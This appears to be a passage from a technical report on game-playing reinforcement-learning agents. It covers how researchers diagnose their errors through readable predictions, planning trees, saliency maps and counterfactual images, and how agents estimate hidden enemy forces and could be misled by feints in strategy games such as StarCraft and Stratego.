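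OpenAI Five would be harder to alter than the Sokoban agent. Its 4,096 units are not laid out like the map, so it is not obvious which ones to change to add a defender to one tower. Each of its five heroes also has a separate hidden state, and changing one might only make that hero behave differently from its teammates. The network updates these states at every step, so researchers might have to repeat the change throughout the attack, as Bush and colleagues did for part of their intervention.

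The researchers would also have to keep the change small. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that successful changes to two language models were 77 and 26 times the size of the differences that normally occur between inputs. Changes of a normal size had little effect. A very large change might make an army turn around without recreating anything that happens when the agent sees a real defender. The researchers could set a sensible limit by using the paired positions to measure how far the hidden state moves when the agent sees the hallucinated soldiers leave.

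## Errors found by inspecting an agent's predictions

Researchers can make an agent readable without a decoder by designing it to predict named outcomes, such as the damage to each base, and to choose its actions from those predictions. A group at Oregon State University did this in Tug of War, a two-lane game it made with the StarCraft II engine. Observers can see which predictions led an agent to favour one lane, and can check some of them against the game's rules.

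### The rules of Tug of War

Each player has a base at their end of the top lane and another at their end of the bottom lane, and wins by destroying either enemy base. The game runs in 30-second waves. Before each wave, both players choose a lane and buy buildings for it. Every building produces one soldier at the start of each wave. Soldiers automatically march down their lane and fight whatever they meet. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player with the most damaged base loses.

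Of the three types of soldier, Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings and Banelings beat Marines. The names come from StarCraft II, but the designers changed the units' strengths. Their buildings have different prices, and players can save money for later waves or buy up to three Pylons, expensive buildings that raise their income. An agent may have from tens to thousands of possible purchases, depending on its budget.

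Tug of War has no fog of war, so players see every soldier and building, and they learn what the opponent has bought as soon as the wave begins. Only the opponent's savings are hidden, and a careful player could work those out. An agent that leaves a lane undefended therefore can't have lost sight of an army. A player could still feint by buying a few soldiers for the top lane, saving the rest of the money and then spending it all on the bottom lane. Nobody appears to have tested an agent this way.

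### Choosing from named predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, trained Tug of War agents that consist of two networks. For each possible purchase, one network predicts what will happen in the rest of the game if the agent makes that purchase and then plays as usual. The other network turns these predictions into a single value:

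Q(s, a) = C(P(s, a))

Here, s is the situation, a is the purchase, P is the list of predictions and C is the second network. The agent makes the purchase with the highest Q. It learns the predictions much as it would learn a value function, except that training counts events such as damage to a base instead of reward.

One version of the agent makes 17 predictions. Twelve are of the damage each type of soldier will do to each of the four bases, four are of the chance that each base will end the game with the lowest health, and one is of the chance that the game will reach 40 waves.

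The agent in the four-quadrant game also split its estimates into parts, but it simply added them up. C can combine the predictions in more complicated ways, for example by giving more weight to damage when a base is likely to fall. This makes it harder to see how much each prediction contributed to a choice. To compare purchases a and b, Lin and colleagues calculate

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ_i w_i [P_i(s, a) − P_i(s, b)]

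The weight w_i is the average effect of prediction i on C as all the predictions move in a straight line from their values for b to their values for a. The contributions add up to the full difference in value between a and b. Another method might divide the credit differently, but the agent uses every prediction in the sum to calculate its choice.

Even with these requirements, the version of the agent with 17 predictions won nearly all its games against the opponent it trained with. In one example, enemy Immortals were threatening its top base, and it bought four Marine buildings and one Baneling building for that lane. It predicted that the Immortals would then do almost no damage there, but would have taken 80% of the top base's health if it had spent the money on the bottom lane.

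### A loss with enough money to defend

Lin and colleagues also describe a game that this agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent. A large attack was coming down the bottom lane, and the agent had enough minerals (1,500) to defend, but it bought only one Baneling building for that lane and lost the base.

The researchers compared this purchase with a larger one for the same lane, of two Marine and four Baneling buildings. The agent correctly predicted that the larger purchase would protect the bottom base. But it also predicted that its Banelings would do a lot of damage in the top lane if it saved the money for more of them, and that predicted damage outweighed the benefit of defending.

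The table uses invented numbers to show how that can happen. It leaves out the other predictions.

| Prediction | Buy one building | Buy six buildings | Weight | Contribution to buying one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the enemy's top base | 60% | 20% | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| Damage to the agent's bottom base | 70% | 30% | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | | +0.08 |

The agent predicts that the larger purchase would prevent 40 percentage points of damage to its own base, but it still prefers the smaller one by 0.08. This could be a mistake because the agent overestimates the damage it will do in the top lane. If buying one building would lead to only 30% damage there, the total would be −0.07 and the agent should defend. The agent may also give too little weight to damage to its own base. With a weight of −0.6 on that damage, the total would be −0.04. Comparing the predicted damage in the top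 lane with the damage the agent actually does there would help distinguish these errors.

Lin and colleagues think the agent probably made this mistake because its training opponent had never beaten it by attacking the bottom lane this way. They recommend training against more varied opponents. Their explanation fits the general argument about self-play, but it is a hypothesis about one game. Retraining the agent against opponents that attack the bottom lane, then checking whether it defends, would be a stronger test.

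In another loss, the agent's top base had about 35% of its health left and enemy Banelings were about to overwhelm it. The agent bought two Baneling buildings for the bottom lane, and the top base fell two waves later. The agent had predicted that an Immortal building in the top lane would reduce the damage, but again it expected to gain more by attacking elsewhere. Lin and colleagues blame overfitting to the fixed training opponent.

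In both games, the agent's predictions reflected the threat and the value of defending, but the agent chose the wrong purchase in its final comparison. The attacks were real, so these errors do not show that feints work on the agent. They are closer to the reverse of AlphaStar's mistake against MaNa, because this agent did too little about a large attack.

A larger version of the agent, with 131 predictions, sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving soldiers. This is impossible whatever the opponent does, so people can recognize the error without replaying the game. The Oregon State group later searched for similarly impossible predictions in an agent that plans ahead.

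### An agent that plans ahead

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a Tug of War agent that builds a tree of possible futures before each purchase. The agent uses three learned components. The first ranks the possible purchases so that the agent can ignore most of them. The second, the transition model, predicts the position 30 seconds later from the current position and both players' purchases. The third estimates the chance of winning from a position.

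The agent looks two waves ahead. For the first wave it considers 20 of its own purchases and 10 of the opponent's, and for the second it considers 5 and 3. It chooses as if the opponent will always make the most damaging reply:

V(s) = max_a min_e V(T(s, a, e))

Here a is the agent's purchase, e is the opponent's, and T is the transition model. V at the end of the tree comes from the learned estimate of the chance of winning. The search procedure is sound, so a bad choice must come from an error in one of the learned components or from not looking far enough ahead.

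People can read the predicted positions, because each one lists the health of the bases, the buildings and the number of soldiers in each part of each lane. Five of the agent's developers and designers spent about four hours examining its trees, using 13 games it had lost. They concentrated on the moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, and found several kinds of error:

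- The agent predicted that a badly damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow.
- It predicted enemy Immortals when the enemy had no building that could produce them.
- When both players bought only for the top lane, different purchases there changed the predicted number of Marines in the bottom lane.
- It predicted that its own base would have almost no health left, then continued the game for another wave and gave itself a chance of winning.
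- After two very similar sequences of purchases, it expected to destroy the enemy's bottom base in one case and the top base in the other.

The developers then wrote a program to search six of the lost games for predictions that a base's health would rise. In four of them, the agent made such a prediction shortly before it lost, in some cases expecting a rise of more than 10%. An agent that expects its own base to recover could underestimate an attack on it. But the program checked only lost games, so the result doesn't show that the error was more common in losses than in wins.

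Lam and colleagues suggest that the agent needed more practice with badly damaged bases. Late in training it won most of its games, so it rarely encountered such bases. If they are right, the agent got less practice, as it became stronger, in the situations where misjudging an attack does the most harm.

### Surprised by nine Marines

Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues use this agent in *Why did my AI agent lose?* to show how a person might trace a loss. The person is invented, but the account draws on what they found in the real agent. At one decision, the agent predicted that the opponent would buy a single Immortal, but the opponent bought nine Marines for the bottom lane. At the next decision, the agent bought for the top lane, and it later lost its bottom base.

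When it made that choice, the agent gave most of its options a 98–99% chance of winning, including many purchases for the bottom lane. It had therefore evaluated defending, but rated it almost the same as attacking elsewhere. At the next decision, its two highest-ranked purchases differed by a single Marine, but it gave one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. A user invented by Tabatabai and colleagues suspects that the transition model was too sensitive to buying Marines.

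Finding such errors is laborious, and people do it better with a fixed procedure. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled experiment with people who knew this type of game. All of them could see the game and the full tree. Some also followed a review process adapted from US Army debriefings, writing down what should happen, what did happen and why. This group was almost six times as likely as the others to find any given error.

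### Checking thousands of predictions

People cannot read every tree, so Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, stored the trees in a database and searched them automatically. They adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software. A user writes a rule describing something that should never happen, and the program finds every prediction that matches it. A rule can describe a single position, such as a soldier with no building to produce it, or a change between positions, such as a base regaining health. Symmetry rules check whether the agent's estimates stay the same when the program swaps the two lanes or the two players.

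The developers tried this on one game that the agent lost, though it normally won 80–90% of its games against agents that did not plan ahead. The game had 29 decisions, and its trees contained 103,520 predicted changes from one position to the next.

| Impossible prediction | Cases | When they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has an Immortal but no building to produce it | 663 | Three decisions |
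| The agent has a Baneling but no building to produce it | 2 | Decision 2 |
| The enemy's top base regains health | 26,540 | Almost every decision from the third onwards |
| The agent's own top base regains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| A base loses health although the other player has no buildings | 6,311 | The first five decisions |

Of the 663 impossible Immortals, 611 appeared in the tree for the agent's last decision before it lost. That tree contained 3,680 positions, so about one in six included an impossible Immortal. The agent may have been counting on defenders that would never arrive. Lam and colleagues suspect that it had learned less about Immortals because it rarely bought them. It made this error only twice with Banelings, which are cheaper and which it bought more often.

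In about a quarter of all the predicted changes, the enemy's top base regained health. This error could make attacking the base look less useful than it was, and the same error about the agent's own base could make defending it look less urgent.

These counts do not show that the errors lost the game. Most positions in a tree belong to plans that the agent rejects, and an impossible soldier matters only if it changes which purchase the agent ranks highest. By the last decision, the agent may already have lost the game. The developers could correct the impossible predictions, run the search again and see whether the agent chose a different purchase.

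People can use the method without knowing the agent well. Seven graduate students who had never seen the game wrote 126 rules in two-hour sessions that included a half-hour tutorial. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described things that should usually be true. One student's rule revealed that the agent sometimes predicted a chance of winning in the top lane after its own base there had fallen to zero health.

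These tools work only with agents whose predictions people can read. AlphaStar does not build a tree of positions or predict the damage to each base, so people have nothing equivalent to inspect. For such agents, researchers have often relied on saliency maps.

### Do saliency maps support the stories told about them?

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps. They found 11 papers that used the maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

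The team then tested some explanations by altering two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall is valuable because it lets the ball get behind the wall and destroy many bricks. The gap was bright on an agent's saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. If so, the gap should have stayed bright wherever it was. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the gap's brightness changed with its position. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

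The other game was Amidar, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's brightness on the agent's maps and its distance from the agent, although closer enemies had seemed brighter, as if the agent were watching for nearby threats. Moving enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

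The maps also often highlighted the displayed score in Amidar. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the agent played worse, so the score affected its behaviour, but the maps looked much the same. Fixing the score at one value affected play differently but also produced similar maps. A map could therefore show the score as important without showing how the agent used it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. They tested one type of agent in two games, so their results do not show that every such explanation is wrong. The maps from the four-quadrant game avoid part of the problem because they show the effect of changing real properties of objects, such as a fort's health.

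Later researchers have also compared agents' maps with where people look. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a study in which the two became more similar as the agents learned. Such comparisons could help explain some failures, but an agent may depend on the same object as a human player for a different reason.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

Another approach is to ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained a network to redraw an Atari image, changing as little as possible to make the agent choose another action. Such an image might show, for example, that an agent would stop shooting if one enemy disappeared.

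The researchers tested the method on two agents that play Space Invaders, where the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching aliens. One agent was normal, and the other could not see the part of the screen containing its ship. After enough training, the two agents had almost equal scores. The ship stayed in the same place in all the redrawn images for the second agent, as one would expect if the ship's visible position had no effect on that agent's choices.

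Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched both agents play and tried to identify the faulty one. Half then saw the redrawn images, while the other half saw real game images in which the agent had acted differently. These real images were chosen for their similarity to the original, as measured by the agent's own network.

| | Redrawn images | Similar real images |
|---|---|---|
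| Identified the faulty agent from video alone | 57% | 63% |
| Identified it after seeing the images | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the exact fault after seeing the images | 60% | 17% |

Nobody who saw the redrawn images had been able to name the fault from the video alone. The real images often confused people because even a collection of 25 million game steps did not always contain a close match. Some real images showed the ship in a different place, which hid the fault. The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant.

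Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished from the redrawn images because the network that drew them had trouble preserving small details. A person could mistake such a disappearance for a change that affected the agent's choice of action. In this experiment, the researchers knew what the agent's fault was because they had created it. With an unfamiliar agent, they would need to make the suggested change in the real game and check that the action changed too.

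Finding a change to the input that alters an agent's decision would be easier for an RTS agent that receives a list of units than for an agent that receives images. Researchers could remove gun towers from a base one at a time until the agent chose to attack it. Every version would be a position that could occur in a game, and researchers would not need a neural network to generate an image of it.

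### Following attention through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make saliency maps more reliable by measuring them throughout training and testing them against behaviour. They added up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged it over a fixed set of game images. They call an object's share of the total saliency the agent's "attention" to that object.

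In Breakout, agents trained with four standard algorithms all shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle early in training, before their results had noticeably improved. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN eventually had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO.

The team then changed the colour of the bricks and calculated the change in score:

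Δr = (score after the change − normal score) / normal score

For DQN and QR-DQN agents, Δr came close to −1 during training, meaning they lost almost all their points, while for A2C and PPO agents it stayed near zero. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of them. QR-DQN agents had normally scored about as well as A2C and PPO agents, so their ordinary scores did not reveal this weakness.

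A second experiment is closer to the problem of decoys. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong with an extra ball that was worth nothing. The agents still paid some attention to it at the end of training. In later tests, where they could reach either ball but not both, they usually played the valuable ball but sometimes went for the worthless one. Training had not fully taught them to ignore a distraction they had seen in every game. However, no opponent was trying to exploit this, and hitting the worthless ball carried no penalty of its own.

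Beylier and colleagues repeated their main Atari and Pong findings with three other ways of calculating saliency, but they still warn that an attention profile alone cannot show that an agent uses a feature. The evidence that the DQN agents relied on the appearance of the bricks is that the score collapsed when the colour was changed.

### When an agent "looks at" defences

Saying that an RTS agent "looks at" a base's defences might mean that it moved its camera there, that the towers were bright on a saliency map, or that the towers affected its decision to attack. The only direct evidence that the towers affected the decision is that the agent decides differently when the towers are changed. AlphaStar, for example, might move its camera to a base for some other reason.

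Researchers could add a gun tower to an enemy base and measure how the agent's probability of attacking that base changes. They would also need to test a harmless building in the same place instead of the tower, because the agent might react to any new object. Suppose the probability of attacking falls from 40% to 20% with the tower, but only from 40% to 38% with the harmless building. If this happens in many different positions, the agent is responding to something specific about towers.

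An agent might still respond too little, like the Tug of War agent that considered the damage it could prevent but had 1,500 minerals left when it lost.

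## Estimating forces the agent cannot see

Some agents, such as ROA-Star, contain a network that estimates what the fog of war hides. The agent uses these estimates to choose its actions, unlike a decoder's predictions, which only researchers use. An agent with good estimates should attack fewer well-defended bases. It may still be easy to fool, because the estimates depend partly on what the opponent lets it see.

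### Updating a belief

Suppose an agent last saw the enemy army 60 seconds ago, in the middle of the map. The army could now be at any of three bases. In earlier games, armies in this position went to the north base 50% of the time, the centre 30% and the south 20%, so the agent starts with those probabilities.

A scout then searches the whole north base and finds no army. The centre and south keep their proportions of 3 to 2, so the centre rises to 60% and the south to 40%. If the scout saw only part of the base, the army might still be there. The general method, Bayes' rule, covers both cases:

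new belief in a base ∝ old belief × probability of the observation if the army is there

The symbol ∝ means that the agent scales the results to add up to 100%. If a partial search of the north finds nothing, but such a search misses an army 20% of the time, the value for the north falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the centre stays at 0.30 and the south at 0.20. After scaling, the beliefs are 17% for the north, 50% for the centre and 33% for the south.

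These beliefs go out of date. The longer the agent goes without another sighting, the more time the army has had to move, perhaps to the north base that the scout found empty.

### What a display does to the estimate

After the full search of the north, the agent sees four soldiers at the south base. Suppose that in its training games, soldiers stood in view at 80% of the bases that held an army and 20% of those that did not. Multiplying the earlier probabilities by these rates gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the south and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the centre, so the agent's estimate that the army is in the south rises from 40% to 73%. It had been about to attack the south, but now it attacks the centre.

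Against opponents like those in training, the agent is right to switch. But suppose this opponent always sends four soldiers to whichever of the two bases does not hold the army. The army is then certainly in the centre, though the agent estimates only a 27% chance of that. An agent that ignored the soldiers would have attacked the south and found it nearly empty. The estimator's arithmetic was correct, but its 80% and 20% figures came from players who were not trying to deceive.

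Training on some deceptive opponents makes the estimator more cautious. If a quarter of the training opponents used this trick, the estimator would give each of the two bases a 50% probability given the four soldiers.

### The StarCraft defogger

*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues at Facebook, 2018) was an early attempt to estimate hidden forces in a full RTS game with deep learning. It presents a "defogger" for StarCraft: Brood War, which divides the map into a grid of squares, up to 16 by 16 on the largest maps. The defogger's input is the number of units of each type that the player can see in each square, plus the terrain and both players' races. An LSTM retains information from earlier sightings.

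The defogger predicts how many units of each type are in every square, including hidden ones, either now or 5, 15 or 30 seconds later. It also predicts which types of building the opponent has anywhere on the map, but it ignores health.

The researchers trained it on about 59,000 human games. A replay shows both what each player saw and what was really on the map, so nobody had to label the data by hand. These games presumably included some feints, in whatever proportion the players used them.

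The team compared the defogger's accuracy with that of simple rules like those StarCraft bots use. The table shows the results for hidden units at the present moment, using the smaller of two sizes of square. Precision is the share of predictions that were correct, and the F1 score combines it with recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume units are where the player last saw them, until the square turns out to be empty | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
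| Never remove a unit once seen | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Defogger | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The defogger did much better than either rule, but more than half of its predictions were still wrong. It predicted which buildings the opponent would have 15 seconds later with an F1 of 0.94, although the best simple rule already scored 0.88. A feint concerns where the army is, which the defogger predicted much less well.

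### What the defogger did for a bot

Synnaeve and colleagues then gave the predictions to a strong bot with hand-written rules. The bot could use them for tactics (where to send its army and when to fight), for deciding what to build, or for both. Each version played 1,820 games against a group of leading bots, and the table shows how often each one won.

| Information about hidden units | Used for tactics | Used for building | Used for both |
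|---|---|---|---|
| Defogger, present moment | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 61% | 66% | 61% |
| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 50% | 59% | 49% |
| True positions, to the nearest square | 57% | 66% | 72% |

The bot won 61% of its games with its normal information. The best version with the defogger won five percentage points more, the same gain as when the bot used true information only for building. Using the defogger for tactics never raised the win rate and often lowered it.

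According to the researchers, errors in what to build tend to even out over time, but errors in tactics do not. The army attacked when the defogger predicted too few enemies, then retreated when it predicted too many, and the bot lost soldiers by switching between the two. An opponent might be able to provoke this by repeatedly showing and hiding a few units. This would look like AlphaStar's marches back and forth against MaNa, although nobody knows whether a changing estimate caused those.

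Even the true positions lowered the win rate when the bot used them only for tactics, so better predictions alone would not have solved the problem. The team had tuned the bot's rules for normal vision and did not change them for the experiment. A learned agent could adjust its tactics to the estimates during training, but it might also learn to depend on them.

### Ataraxos

The strongest evidence that an explicit estimate can succeed against skilled human bluffers comes from Stratego, the board game in which DeepNash learned to bluff. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. The match took place in July 2025, and *Nature* published the research in its October 1, 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA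 fait tomber Stratego*.

Ataraxos has a move network, which proposes moves and predicts the result of the game, and a belief network, which estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The belief network learned from games that the finished move network played against itself, where the true identities were available. It estimates the hidden pieces one at a time, basing each estimate partly on the earlier ones. For example, if it has already assigned the opponent's only 10 to one piece, it can avoid giving another piece the same rank.

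Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. The belief network draws a sample of possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. With 20 legal moves, it draws about 50 arrangements.
2. The program tries every legal move in every arrangement. After the first move, the move network plays both sides until 40 moves have passed. This makes about 1,000 short games.
3. The move network predicts who will win from each final position, and the program averages these predictions for each legal move.
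4. The program raises the probability of moves with good averages and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the play varied, the last step is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(q / 0.02)

where q is a move's average predicted result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If two moves start out equally likely and their averages differ by 0.04, the better one ends up with a probability of 88%.

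### How much the belief network adds

Sokota and colleagues tested the search with different sources of belief. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 70-point lead means winning about 60% of games.

| Version | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| Search, assuming the opponent plays at random | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
| Search with the belief network | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |

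The version that assumes random play can still use the rules to eliminate possibilities. For example, a piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb. The belief network can also learn from how good players behave, such as which pieces they chase or protect, though a bluff falsifies this information. Learning from this behavior seems to add about 70 points, but the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

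Ataraxos has an advantage over the estimator in the three-base example because its training opponent bluffed. Human players found its pieces hard to read and said it used some bluffs they would consider too risky. Its belief network therefore learned from games in which a threatening piece was sometimes weak. But the network learned how often Ataraxos bluffs, and a human may bluff more often or in other ways. Sokota and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to help it cope with unfamiliar opponents.

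The match was a reasonable test of this because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and would receive a bonus for each win or draw. In Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego that requires more bluffing, Niemeijer lost to the move network alone by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. With search and the belief network, the program then won a second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though Niemeijer had had 50 games of practice against its style. Neither match isolates the response to bluffs. KataGo also looked unbeatable until researchers trained attackers against it, and nobody appears to have trained an attacker against Ataraxos.

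The program also needs a term that limits the search's influence by keeping the final choice close to the move network's original probabilities. When the researchers removed this term, the program's rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the version with no search. They concluded that the search had overfitted to peculiarities of the move network that other opponents did not share. In an RTS game, an agent that acted on every small change in its estimate of a hidden army could have a similar problem.

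### From Stratego to an RTS game

Ataraxos can see where every enemy piece is, and a piece never changes rank. A StarCraft agent may not know how many units the enemy has, or their types and locations, and all of this can change while it is looking elsewhere.

The search would also be too slow. It took about 1.26 seconds per move on a powerful graphics processor while the opponent waited. AlphaStar acted about every 370 milliseconds in a game that never paused. A thousand short games are enough to try every legal move in Stratego several times, but they would cover almost none of the roughly 10²⁶ choices AlphaStar has at each step. At AlphaStar's pace, 40 steps would cover only about 15 seconds, which may not be long enough for an army to reach its target.

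An RTS agent could compare a few plans, such as attacking the north, attacking the south or staying at home. It would sample 50 possible positions for the enemy army, simulate each plan against every position and average each plan's results.

The defogger's predictions would not be enough for this, because it predicts each square separately. If an army of 20 soldiers is equally likely to be at either of two bases, the defogger may predict about ten at each. An attack with 15 soldiers then looks promising at either base, although it would actually meet either 20 soldiers or none. Ataraxos avoids this problem by sampling complete arrangements.

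Such a search could be tested in Generals.io, a game with hidden armies and simultaneous moves. This would take little compute, because Straka and colleagues released a simulator that plays more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor.

### Beliefs learned from winning

Straka and colleagues trained a Generals.io agent that has no separate belief network, but they found that one of its 56 attention heads (parts of a transformer that control which information the network combines) seemed to track the enemy general. In 2,048 self-play games, they looked at turns after the players had met but before the agent had seen the general. The head gave the most weight to the correct patch of three by three cells on 32% of these turns, and was at most one patch away on 79%. Random guessing would achieve 1.6% and 12%.

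In one game, the head's attention narrowed between turns 44 and 55 without any new sighting of the enemy. Straka and colleagues suggest that an opponent starting nearby would already have attacked, so the lack of an attack made the closer locations less likely. They did not test whether this head affects the agent's moves. The general stays in one place, so finding it is easier than tracking an army.

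The agent won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a program with hand-written rules and an explicit belief about what it cannot see. Human.exe tracks armies into the fog along several possible routes and uses the public totals to estimate what is hidden. An agent can evidently play very well without an explicit belief, though the two programs differ in too many ways for this result to show that such beliefs are useless.

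### Scouting

Estimates also depend on how often the agent looks. *Learning to Play* points out that StarCraft players have to explore the map actively to learn what the opponent is doing. In the three-base example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the army is in the centre and a 40% chance that it is in the south. With the two-base game's payoffs of +10 and −6, attacking the south is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 points. A scout that reliably finds the army would raise this to 10, so scouting is worth up to 6.4 points, minus any points lost by using the scout and waiting. If the agent were already 95% sure of the army's location, scouting would be worth at most 0.8 points.

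Rewarding an agent for winning may teach it little about scouting. A scout helps only if the agent changes its plan in response to what the scout sees. Early in training, the agent has not learned to do this, so sending a scout just takes away a worker or soldier. Training then discourages scouting, which gives the agent fewer chances to learn how to use the information. ROA-Star's developers added a separate reward for scouting, which improved the agent's predictions.

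The Generals.io agent learned from wins and losses alone, but scouting is easier to learn in that game. Players see the cells they own and those next to them, so every conquest also reveals part of the map. Straka and colleagues still had to begin training with the two generals only two to six steps apart, because an untrained agent on the full map almost never found the enemy general. They then increased the distance in stages.

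An opponent who notices a scout can let it see an empty base and move the army in after it leaves. An agent trained only against players who ignore scouts may trust the sighting for too long.

Killing the scout can mislead the agent too. Suppose that in training, scouts died before seeing anything at 90% of the bases that held an army and 30% of those that did not. If a scout dies on its way to the south base, the agent's estimate of the chance that the army is there rises from 40% to 67%. An opponent can produce this error by building two gun towers on the approach to an otherwise empty base. A scout posted on the road between the bases would be harder to deceive, since the opponent would have to march a large force past it or use hallucinations.

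### Opponent inference in 2026

Several studies from 2026 examine inference under fog of war, but none of those found for this report tests resistance to feints. The closest RTS task is in *RTSGameBench* (2026), which evaluates AI models that process both images and text. The model has ten minutes to destroy a target inside a fortified base and must scout to learn how the base is defended. The harder levels double and triple the strength of the base, but the task has no decoys.

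*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) uses a model to predict what a player will see a few seconds later. The model is instructed to remove enemy units that move into the fog, so it does not estimate hidden forces. *InfoChess* (2026), which studies a board game about controlling information, uses a network to estimate where the enemy king is, with another output for which squares the opponent can see. An RTS agent could use a similar output to judge whether the enemy knew it was being watched. However, the InfoChess network was trained on games played by agents that moved at random or followed a simple rule, so it had little chance to learn about deliberate deception.

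*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) measures how much an agent gains from predicting where its opponent is heading. Two players compete for food on a small grid with fog, and a network makes the predictions. On a map with seven scattered pieces of food and thick fog, the agent with predictions collected 3.33 pieces on average, compared with 2.69 for an agent without them. When the researchers replaced the predictions with zeros during play, the first agent's average fell to 2.23, lower than that of the agent that never had predictions.

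The agent depended on its estimates, so a feint that made them wrong might make it play worse. The test cannot show how much worse, because a prediction of all zeros is itself unfamiliar to the agent, and each average comes from only three training runs. The predictions gave well-trained agents almost no advantage against an opponent that could see through the fog and raced to the food nearest the agent.

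The training opponents headed for food without trying to deceive anyone, but the method could train an estimator to account for feints. After each game, the program labels every step with the food that the opponent reached next. If an opponent walked towards one piece and then turned to take another, the label for the whole approach would be the second piece. With enough such games, the network could learn how well an opponent's first steps predict its target.
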